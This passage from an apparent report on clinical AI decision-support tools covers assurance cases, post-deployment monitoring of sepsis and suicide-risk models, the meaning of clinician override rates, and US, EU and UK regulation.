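The method has since spread beyond mental health. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a tool that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The paper argues that developers can equalise a statistical measure of fairness without removing the causes of unfair treatment, and that work on fairness usually ignores the clinicians who use the tool. *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* (Burr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to computer models that mirror a real object or organ, including the heart. The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York now run a free online platform where teams can build cases, comment on them and reuse one another's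 patterns (Alan Turing Institute, *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*). Shared patterns should reduce the time the method takes, which the institute's case study for the UK government, *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*, names as its main limitation. They could also encourage the box-ticking that the policy-maker complained about.

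### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, from Imperial College London, is a real clinical model for which a team has tried to produce safety evidence. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. It was trained on intensive care records by reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to select actions that lead to rewards. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

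Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, followed a York procedure that turns clinical hazards into requirements for the model. Doctors disagree on the right doses for sepsis, so the team looked for doses that are plainly dangerous. It defined four hazards and counted how often doctors had created them in records covering 984,269 decision points.

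| Hazard | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, and the patient gets no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, and the patient gets the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid, and the patient gets none | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, and the patient gets the maximum | 9,409 | 37.4% |

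In three of the four situations, the original model recommended the hazardous choice less often than doctors had made it, although the difference in the third could have been due to chance. Festor and colleagues then added a safety constraint by subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the records matched one of the hazards, and trained the model again. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous choices, while the original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929.

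The retrained model made only 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors, by its developers' own definition of unsafe. The constraint only penalised these decisions, so the model could still choose one if the predicted reward outweighed the penalty. A rule could have blocked all of them, but some may have been right. Doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose after a brain haemorrhage, and the records probably included some dying patients whose low pressure was deliberately left untreated. Doctors also tended to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill. Some of their "unsafe" decisions may therefore have been good judgement, which weakens the claim that the model was safer than they were.

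Retraining seemed to reduce the model's performance only slightly. On a scale based on the model's rewards, Festor and colleagues estimated a value of 90 for the retrained model, 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. But they used old records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed advice that they never received. They also counted hazardous choices in the records that the model was trained on, so the counts do not show how it would behave with new patients.

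Festor and colleagues did not assess whether avoiding the four hazards improves patients' outcomes, and they left out other known dangers, such as giving rapid fluids to someone with heart failure. Nobody had tested the retrained model on a ward or studied what doctors would do with its advice. The team describes its approach as necessary but not sufficient. In a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers had already described the original model as a proof of concept.

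Some of the same researchers later tested how doctors respond to bad advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose doses for six patients, saw a recommendation that the researchers had written, and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors said they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

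The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Counting them is reasonable where a senior doctor is always available. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe doses were extreme, which makes them easier to spot than most errors. Doctors also gave unsafe advice about as much weight as safe advice when they revised their own doses. Even a small move towards an extreme dose can be dangerous, so an assurance case that relied only on the 83% figure would miss part of the risk.

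### A case for a referral-ranking tool

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* observes that assurance cases built around an AI model's properties do not fully address how clinicians and AI interact. The top goal of a case for a referral tool should therefore cover both the model's properties and this interaction. The service in this example is invented, and all figures and thresholds are illustrative.

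Twelve psychologists receive 6,000 referrals a year from family doctors. A psychologist reads each referral letter and records whether the referral is urgent, then sees the software's ranking and makes the final decision. About 300 referrals a year are urgent. Before the service bought the software, psychologists ranked 30 of those too low.

**Top goal:** Psychologists and the tool together rank no more than 20 of the 300 urgent referrals too low.

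**Context:** This service, adult patients, letters from family doctors, the current version of the software, and psychologists who always record their own view first.

The assurance case assumes that a panel of senior clinicians, reading the full record later without seeing the tool's ranking, can tell which referrals were urgent. It also assumes that the tool is working when nearly all of these referrals arrive.

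The strategy is to argue separately about referrals the tool ranks correctly, referrals it ranks wrongly, and days when it is down, and then to argue that the staff will stay able to do their part.

The top goal determines how often psychologists have to catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool ranks 36 of the 300 urgent referrals too low. On the other 264 it is right, but psychologists overrule it and get 3% wrong, or about eight. If *r* is the share of the tool's 36 mistakes that psychologists put right:

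urgent referrals ranked too low = 8 + 36 × (1 − r)

To keep the total at 20, *r* has to be at least two-thirds. That is demanding, given that the British breast-screening readers caught only 39% of the cancers their AI had missed. If the psychologists did no better, they would rank 30 urgent referrals too low, as many as before the service bought the tool.

| Claim | Evidence | Illustrative failure threshold |
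|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks few urgent referrals too low, whatever the patient's background | Old referrals from this service that the developer has never seen | More than 12% too low overall, or more than 20% in any group large enough to test |
| Psychologists reject wrong advice often enough | 120 urgent referrals with a planted low ranking, ten for each psychologist, mixed with correctly ranked ones | Psychologists keep fewer than 91 as urgent |
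| The urgent list stays short enough to manage | Weekly counts | More than 12 referrals marked urgent every week for a month |
| Psychologists keep their unaided skill | A test without the tool every six months, with 20 urgent letters and 60 others for each psychologist | They rank more than 36 of the 240 urgent letters too low |
| The service is safe during an outage | Two drills a year, including one in which the tool fails without an error message | Staff take more than 30 minutes to notice, or a referral is still unread at the end of the next working day |

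For the claim about wrong advice, a result of 80 out of 120 would be exactly two-thirds, but psychologists whose true rate was lower could reach it by luck. At 91 out of 120, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is just above two-thirds, provided that psychologists do not differ much from one another. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as overlooking the risk in a letter where the only sign of danger is half a sentence about giving away possessions. If the service used only glaring errors, like those in the sepsis simulation, it would learn little about the errors that psychologists miss.

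Psychologists who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully than usual, so the service could slip letters about fictional patients into the ordinary queue. A second clinician could also reread a random sample of real referrals that both the psychologist and the tool had marked as routine.

A psychologist could also pass the test by marking every referral urgent, so the case needs the claim about the urgent list. About six truly urgent referrals arrive each week. If staff can see 12 people quickly but mark 30 as urgent, the people in most danger may be among the 18 who have to wait.

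The skill test uses the psychologists' record from before the tool was introduced as its baseline. They ranked 10% of urgent referrals too low, which would be 24 of the test's 240 letters. If their skill had not changed, and each psychologist received different letters, they would rank more than 36 too low by chance in fewer than one test in a hundred. If their error rate had doubled, the test would detect it about 97% of the time. At three minutes a letter, the test takes each psychologist four hours. New staff have no record from before the tool, so they should pass the same test before they see the tool's rankings.

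An outage that everyone notices is fairly easy to handle. About 24 referrals arrive each working day, and if reading one unaided takes six minutes, the team needs less than two and a half hours to read them all. Despotou and colleagues use prompts such as asking what follows if a step is missing or wrong, and these help identify worse failures. The software might keep showing yesterday's list, or label every letter it has not read "routine" by default. The drills should therefore include a silent failure, and the screen should show "not ranked" for any letter the software has not read.

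The outage claim depends on the skill claim, because an outage is safe only if the psychologists can still rank referrals without the tool. If they fail the skill test, the service should treat both claims as failed. It should also doubt the claim about wrong advice, since catching the tool's errors probably takes the same skill.

### Objections and replies

The service or supplier that writes a case usually wants people to accept it, and someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. The best-known example is the case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review, as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), called that case "a lamentable job from start to finish".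 The case had missed the key dangers, and the people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe.

The usual answer is to have someone independent attack the case. For the referral tool, a clinician from another service could write the planted errors and look for patients who came to harm after a low ranking. This should help a good deal, but reviewers have biases too. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a case free of confirmation bias is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to produce.

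Some writers on AI safety want a second document, a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has already reviewed and rejected this method, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not accompany them. A service can still ask a reviewer to look for flaws without commissioning a second formal document.

Developers can also choose evidence that suits them. The Imperial College team defined the four hazards, set the size of the penalty by trial and error, and judged the result on its own training records. These choices are normal in early research, and the team published enough detail for readers to see them. In an assurance case for a product on sale, the buyer should fix the thresholds before anyone sees the results and keep the test referrals away from the developer. A small psychology service may not have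 the staff for this, so several services could share a set of test referrals.

It is also hard to say how much confidence a finished case deserves. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure of each of the five claims about the referral tool. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 90%. If no two can be false at once, it is 50%, the lowest possible. The claims about skill, outages and wrong advice clearly depend on one another, but nobody knows how strongly. The 90% figures are opinions, and the calculation ignores hazards nobody thought of. NASA researchers who reviewed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results.

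Habli and colleagues suggest attaching a separate argument to each weak point in the case, explaining why confidence in that point is justified. In the referral case, one such argument would explain why the panel's judgement of urgency can be trusted, perhaps by reporting how often two panels agree. These arguments show a reviewer which points to challenge, though they don't produce an overall number.

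Finally, the model may change after someone has approved the case. If the supplier updates the referral tool, the results of the last skill test still stand, because psychologists took it without the tool, but the measured accuracy no longer applies. The results of the wrong-advice test may not apply either, since the new version will make different mistakes. The threshold for how many of these mistakes psychologists must catch may also have to change. If the new version ranked 60 of the 300 urgent referrals too low, psychologists would have to catch about 79% of its mistakes to meet the top goal. If it ranked only 18 too low, they would have to catch a little over a third.

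Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues argue that work on an assurance case should begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired. They compare this with aircraft engines, whose safety depends on the choices engineers make throughout development as well as on the final tests. For the referral tool, the service would record the software version beside each piece of evidence, repeat the affected tests after every update, and add live monitoring results to the case. The service can only do this if it knows when the supplier changes the model, so the contract should require the supplier to tell it.

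### Whether assurance cases work

Habli and colleagues, who develop and promote assurance cases, acknowledge that organisations adopt them because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that they make systems safer. In an earlier paper, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that most other safety activities also lack such evidence. It is therefore unfair to single out assurance cases for criticism, but a busy service still needs a reason to write one.

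Leveson has argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates than others. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a bold statement. The difference in rates is weak evidence for or against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without one. British industries often adopted the method after a disaster, so a simple comparison between industries would make it look worse than it is. Comparing accident rates before and after adoption would make it look too effective, because a disaster usually prompts other improvements at the same time.

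The evidence on assurance cases in healthcare is mostly opinion. Despotou and colleagues concluded that their framework made the causes of harm clearer and exposed gaps in the evidence, but they were judging their own work from their own experience. In the Turing Institute's survey, 12 of 15 people thought that an assurance case would help to communicate that a product is trustworthy, but this does not show that it would raise justified trust. A well-written case might make clinicians trust a bad tool as much as a good one, just as explanations sometimes persuade people to accept wrong advice. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians equally polished cases for a sound tool and a flawed one and comparing their trust in each.

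Even without such studies, writing a case can prompt a service to collect information that it would otherwise lose. The referral example depends on knowing that psychologists ranked 30 of 300 urgent referrals too low before the tool arrived. A service that starts measuring only once the tool is running can no longer measure how well its staff worked before.

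## Whether a tool still works after it is deployed

A tool can become less accurate without any update, because patients and the records about them change. This is hard for individual clinicians to notice because each sees few alerts. Suppose 20% of a tool's alerts are correct, so a doctor who receives 20 alerts a year sees about four correct ones. If the share fell to 10%, she would see about two, but she would also see two or fewer in about one year in five if nothing had changed. A hospital that pooled 2,000 alerts would see the number of correct ones fall from about 400 to about 200, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance.

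Missed patients are even harder to notice than false alarms, because a false alarm appears on the screen, while a patient the tool has missed looks the same as a patient who is well. Sánchez similarly says that a clinician can recognise some contradictions at the bedside, but a loss of accuracy across a whole group of patients can go undetected in routine use. His example is a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had installed. Outside researchers found it inaccurate, though their data cover less than a year and cannot show whether it had ever been more accurate.

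### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays there in 2018 and 2019.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
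| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and triggered no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis (its positive predictive value). An alert had most to add for patients whose sepsis doctors had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics, but only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, were in this group.

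Epic had reported much better results. It gave the model an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%, while the Michigan team found 63%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 50%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap mainly by how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising that a doctor is already treating sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition matters less to patients and hospitals.

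In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it. Its AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original on the same patients. When both versions were set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. This is an improvement, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results came out.

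Hospitals cannot safely copy each other's settings. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the new version's alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count came back, because the model gives no reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

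These figures may also greatly understate how many false alarms staff see. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an unadjusted copy of the new version at three hospitals around Boston. Counting each hospital stay once gave about six false alerts for every true one, while counting predictions hour by hour gave about 24. The hourly count is harsh because it treats an alert ten hours before sepsis as false, but it is closer to what a nurse experiences over a shift.

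Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce this burden. But in the Boston data, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC to 53%, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms triggered the muting of later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital should therefore test its muting rule along with the model.

### Why most suicide alerts are wrong

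Sepsis affected 7% of the hospital stays in the Michigan study. Suicide attempts are much rarer, and when a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alarms. The positive predictive value depends on the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition or will have the outcome:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

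Suppose 0.2% of patients will attempt suicide in the period a tool covers, and the tool has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%:

(0.5 × 0.002) / (0.5 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) ≈ 0.02

About 2% of the tool's alerts are correct. Among 100,000 patients, 200 will attempt suicide. The tool flags 100 of them, but it also flags 4,990 of the 99,800 who will not.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 100,000 patients | Share correct |
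|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5,090 | 2% |
| 100% | 95% | 5,190 | 4% |
| 50% | 99% | 1,098 | 9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 200 | 50% |

Catching every attempt would raise the share of correct alerts to only 4%, because nearly all the alerts come from the much larger group of people who will not attempt suicide. The National Elf Service's *Predicting suicide attempts in adolescents* gives another example, in which prevalence is 1%, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and only 8% of positive results are correct. A far more specific model would help, so the article's conclusion that no machine-learning technique can solve this problem is slightly too strong. But developers usually gain specificity by raising the alert threshold, which makes the tool miss more people.

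An alert that is correct 2% of the time still identifies people at ten times the average risk. That can justify steps that take little time and do little harm if the alert is wrong, such as reading the record, phoning the patient, asking about suicidal thoughts or offering to write a safety plan. It cannot by itself justify detaining someone in hospital, because 49 of every 50 people detained would not have attempted suicide. But if each alert led to even a 20-minute conversation, staff would spend about 17 hours for every person correctly flagged.

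The absence of an alert justifies even less. It lowers the estimated risk of an attempt from 0.2% to about 0.1%, and half of attempts would be among patients without an alert, so a psychologist should still ask her usual questions. Those questions also miss people. In *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation on the US Department of Veterans Affairs' work, McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts.

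### REACH VET

The department's REACH VET programme accepts very low sensitivity to keep its monthly list short. It lists the veterans with the top 0.1% of scores at each facility, about 6,000 people nationally. This keeps the workload predictable, but a veteran with a given score could be listed at one facility and not at another.

A coordinator at each facility opens the list and notifies the clinician responsible for each veteran. The clinician must then review the veteran's care, consider improvements, contact the veteran and record what was done. McCarthy reports that clinicians completed the review for 46% of listed veterans in March 2017 and for 99% by September 2021. These figures don't measure how well clinicians did the work.

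*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) recalculated the original model's scores for five months of 2018. On average, 3.4 of the 6,276 veterans on the list (0.05%) died by suicide within 30 days, which was 19 times the rate among other patients. About 98% of the veterans who died by suicide were not on the list. Even if the list had included all 179 veterans who died by suicide in an average month, its positive predictive value for deaths would have been just under 3%.

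The model did better at identifying veterans who would attempt or die by suicide. About 5% of those on the list did so within 30 days, although 85% of the attempts and deaths were among veterans not on it. Any successful outreach would make the model look less accurate than it was.

People join the list when things are going badly, so many would improve anyway, and researchers have to allow for this when they measure the programme's effect. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) compared listed veterans with those ranked just below the cut-off. They subtracted the difference between equivalent groups from 2014 and 2015, before the programme began. Listed veterans had more new safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but no fewer deaths.

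The size of the effect on attempts is uncertain. McCarthy and colleagues estimated a fall of two percentage points before adjusting for age and sex, and of five points after. The adjustment made a surprisingly large difference, given that the groups differed little in age or sex.

In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed veterans for up to two years and again found no effect on suicide deaths. They estimated an 8% lower risk over two years, but the data are consistent with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year. The programme may therefore save some lives, but nobody has shown that it does.

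The original model also had a problem that no individual clinician was likely to discover. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) describes a 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation that reports on women. The investigation found that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and partner violence, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. Government Executive (2024) reported on a bill that would have required the department to add both factors.

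The department has used a new version, REACH VET 2.0, since June 2025. It includes both factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says the new version identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. But clinicians' records understate sexual trauma. One in three women veterans tells a department clinician that she has experienced it, while anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three may have. The model may therefore still underestimate the risk for women who have not told a clinician.

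The new version was trained on data from 2016 to 2019, and the original programme was running for most of that time. If outreach had saved many of the people on the list, the new model would have learned that patients like them were safer than they really are. The evaluations found no effect on deaths, so any distortion is probably small, but a more successful programme would face a bigger problem when it retrained its model.

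### How the alert appears on the screen

An alert can help only if someone acts on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the estimate was at least 2%, which happened at 8% of visits, the clinician saw either a pop-up window or only a line of text in a side panel.

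Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk at 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of visits with the side panel alone. They recorded an assessment in the notes for 22% of the pop-up visits and 4% of the side-panel visits, compared with 8% of visits in the same clinics a year earlier. The side panel alone therefore seems to have had no benefit, though the comparison with the previous year was not randomised.

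The trial was too small to test whether the pop-up prevents suicide attempts. The researchers found no recorded attempts in either group, although the average predicted risk of about 3.4% implied about 19 among the 561 patients. Other hospitals may have treated some patients after an attempt, and some attempts may have gone unrecorded. But the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics, and a neurologist seeing a few flagged patients a month could not have known that.

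### A monitoring scheme

A service can detect such problems if it collects cases centrally. In the invented referral service from the assurance case, for example, 12 psychologists record their own view of 6,000 referrals a year before they see the tool's ranking.

The easiest check is for drift, a change over time in the data that the tool receives or in the scores it produces. Each week, the service would record the number of missing fields, patients' ages, referral sources and the share of patients that the tool marks urgent. If the tool usually marks 8% urgent, or about nine patients a week, a weekly count anywhere from four to 15 could be due to chance. A lasting change in the monthly total would be a reason to investigate.

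Drift does not prove that a tool has become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the share of patients triggering Epic's original sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were right. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. If the number had halved, staff would probably have taken longer to notice. A service needs to decide in advance who can switch the tool off.

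Next, the service has to measure accuracy, which requires someone to establish the right answers. The assurance case's panel of senior clinicians could review a random sample of referrals every three months. The sample must include referrals that the tool marked routine, because reviewing only those marked urgent cannot find the patients it missed. If the tool misses 36 urgent referrals a year, a random sample of 500 routine ones would contain only about three of them, so the panel should also review referrals that fell just below the urgent threshold and all patients who had a crisis while waiting.

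The service should break these results down by patient group, because a good average can hide poor results in one group. In the Boston study, the sepsis model caught 62% of cases overall but only 35% among patients under 34, compared with 67% among those over 69. The youngest group had only 54 cases, so its true figure could plausibly be between about 24% and 49%, but even the top of that range is poor. A single psychology service will have even fewer cases in some groups and may have to pool its results with those of other services.

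The tool can also influence the "right answers" used to judge it. Doctors who see a sepsis alert may order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis in the four-system study depended partly on those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the new version's accuracy, though sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals introduced it. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, with the scores hidden from staff, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A service should therefore test a tool silently before its staff rely on it, and run each new version silently alongside the old one before switching.

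### What a falling override rate means

The service should also track the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that clinicians reject. This rate is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Suppose another tool makes 2,000 recommendations a year, 200 of them wrong, and clinicians reject 11% of all its recommendations. If the rate later falls to 8%, the drop could have at least three causes.

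| What changed | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Override rate | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 130 of 200 | 90 of 1,800 | 11% | 70 |
| The tool makes half as many errors | 65 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 8% | 35 |
| Clinicians check less carefully | 70 of 200 | 90 of 1,800 | 8% | 130 |
| Clinicians reject less of the right advice | 130 of 200 | 30 of 1,800 | 8% | 70 |

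The override rate is the same whether the tool has improved or clinicians have become less watchful, but clinicians accept nearly four times as many errors in the second case. Reviewing the overrides alone would not reveal the difference, because the share that were justified falls from 59% to 41% if the tool has improved and to 44% if clinicians have become less watchful. That share rises to 81% if clinicians have only become less likely to reject good advice.

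The service therefore has to review advice that clinicians accepted. In a random sample of 400 accepted recommendations, a panel would find about eight errors if the tool had improved and about 28 if clinicians had become less careful. Planting errors, which the assurance case already requires, tests clinicians more directly.

The timing of a fall can also help to identify its cause. A sudden fall in the week of a software update suggests that the tool changed, while a slow fall with no update suggests a change in the clinicians. Before drawing either conclusion, the service should check whether anyone changed how alerts are displayed. In the Vanderbilt trial, which used the same model in the same clinics, clinicians decided to assess ten times as often when the alert appeared as a pop-up.

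It also helps to compare the tool's ranking with the psychologists' views before they see it. If the two agree more often over time, either the tool has improved or the psychologists have learned to anticipate it. If the two differ as often as before, but the psychologists change their views more often after seeing the ranking, they are deferring to the tool more.

The service should then check what happened after overrides. When a psychologist downgrades a referral that the tool marked urgent, the service would check whether the patient had a crisis before the first appointment. When she upgrades a routine one, the clinician who sees the patient would record whether the case was urgent. Comparing these patients with those for whom she followed the tool would be misleading, because her decision changes how soon they receive care. Serious harm is also too rare to be a useful measure across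 a few hundred overrides, so the panel should assess whether each decision was reasonable given what the psychologist knew. It should review accepted advice in the same way, because psychologists will learn that agreeing with the tool is safer for them if only overrides can lead to criticism.

Periodically testing clinicians without the tool can help show why they have become less watchful and whether training would help. If psychologists rank referrals worse on their own than they used to, they have probably lost skill and need practice. If they rank them as well as before but accept more planted errors when using the tool, more practice is unlikely to help. The service should instead find out whether they have too many referrals to read, or have stopped checking because the tool is so often right.

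## Regulation, professional rules and liability

Few laws require a service to test its own staff in this way. Most rules apply to the software or its supplier and rely on the clinician to catch the errors that remain. If she misses one and a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide who was at fault.

### United States

Whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees a decision-support tool depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis of its advice. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines. It must support the decision of a health professional, which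 includes psychologists, without directing it. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that marks polyps or suspicious areas on mammograms fails the first condition, so the FDA regulates it as a device. A tool that ranks several antidepressants using a patient's record could meet all four conditions and be sold without FDA review.

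FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The screen should also show anything unusual about the particular case, such as missing data. These recommendations also cover complex and proprietary software, but they are not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

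From such information, a psychologist in the invented referral service would learn that the tool ranks 12% of urgent referrals too low, but not which ones. The legal test depends on what the developer intends to make possible, so a tool can pass even if clinicians seldom review its advice and accept most of its mistakes.

FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency has not defined "time critical". In its examples, FDA will keep overseeing software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, but does not intend to enforce device rules for some longer-term predictions. A score for suicide risk over the next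 30 days falls between these cases. The examples also concern the urgency of the task, not the clinician's workload, although a psychologist with six minutes for each referral may have no time for a review either.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. Such software normally fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that names a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable. However, a tool that has missed something will also rate the alternatives as improbable. FDA expects the clinician to review the diagnosis, but the software gives her no alternatives to compare it with.

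FDA first issued these changes on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered unusual for changes of this size. FDA replaced that version on 29 January.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, regulates therapists as well as software. It allows licensed professionals to use AI for administrative and supplementary work, but they must review and approve any treatment plan the AI generates and take full responsibility for its output. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. A therapist using AI on recorded or transcribed sessions needs the client's written consent. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

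The ban on detecting mental states could prevent a psychologist from using software that infers low mood from a client's voice, even if she makes the diagnosis herself. The approval rule may be much easier to satisfy. The Act sets no standard for the review, so a therapist who approves each draft after reading it for ten seconds could technically comply.

### European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also enable these people to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

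Many clinical tools will count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because EU device law requires an outside body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. In July 2026, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. Device law continues to apply in the meantime.

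Making users aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it, since planted errors misled even the Pakistani physicians trained to evaluate AI output. A supplier might try to comply with Article 14 by adding an on-screen warning. A stricter regulator could ask for evidence that users reject enough wrong advice, but the article sets no minimum rate. Neither article requires anyone to check whether overseers could still do the work without the system, though overseers who have lost the skill arguably no longer have the "necessary competence".

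### United Kingdom

In Britain, software with a medical purpose is a medical device, and its risk class determines who checks it. NHS Providers explain that manufacturers of Class I products, the lowest-risk class, declare for themselves that the product meets the rules and then register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). An independent approved body must assess products in the higher classes.

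Many AI products are in Class I. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, concluded that this classification leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood and that some may need more oversight. The MHRA does not apply the device rules to software that only transcribes or summarises clinical conversations, or drafts letters, for a clinician to review. Yet a summary that leaves out a patient's remark about suicide could mislead a psychologist as badly as a wrong risk score.

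England's clinical safety standards cover some of this gap, because they apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer, and DCB0160 the organisation that deploys the software, to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. If they list over-reliance or loss of skill as a hazard, they have to deal with it, but they could miss both if they think only about software faults.

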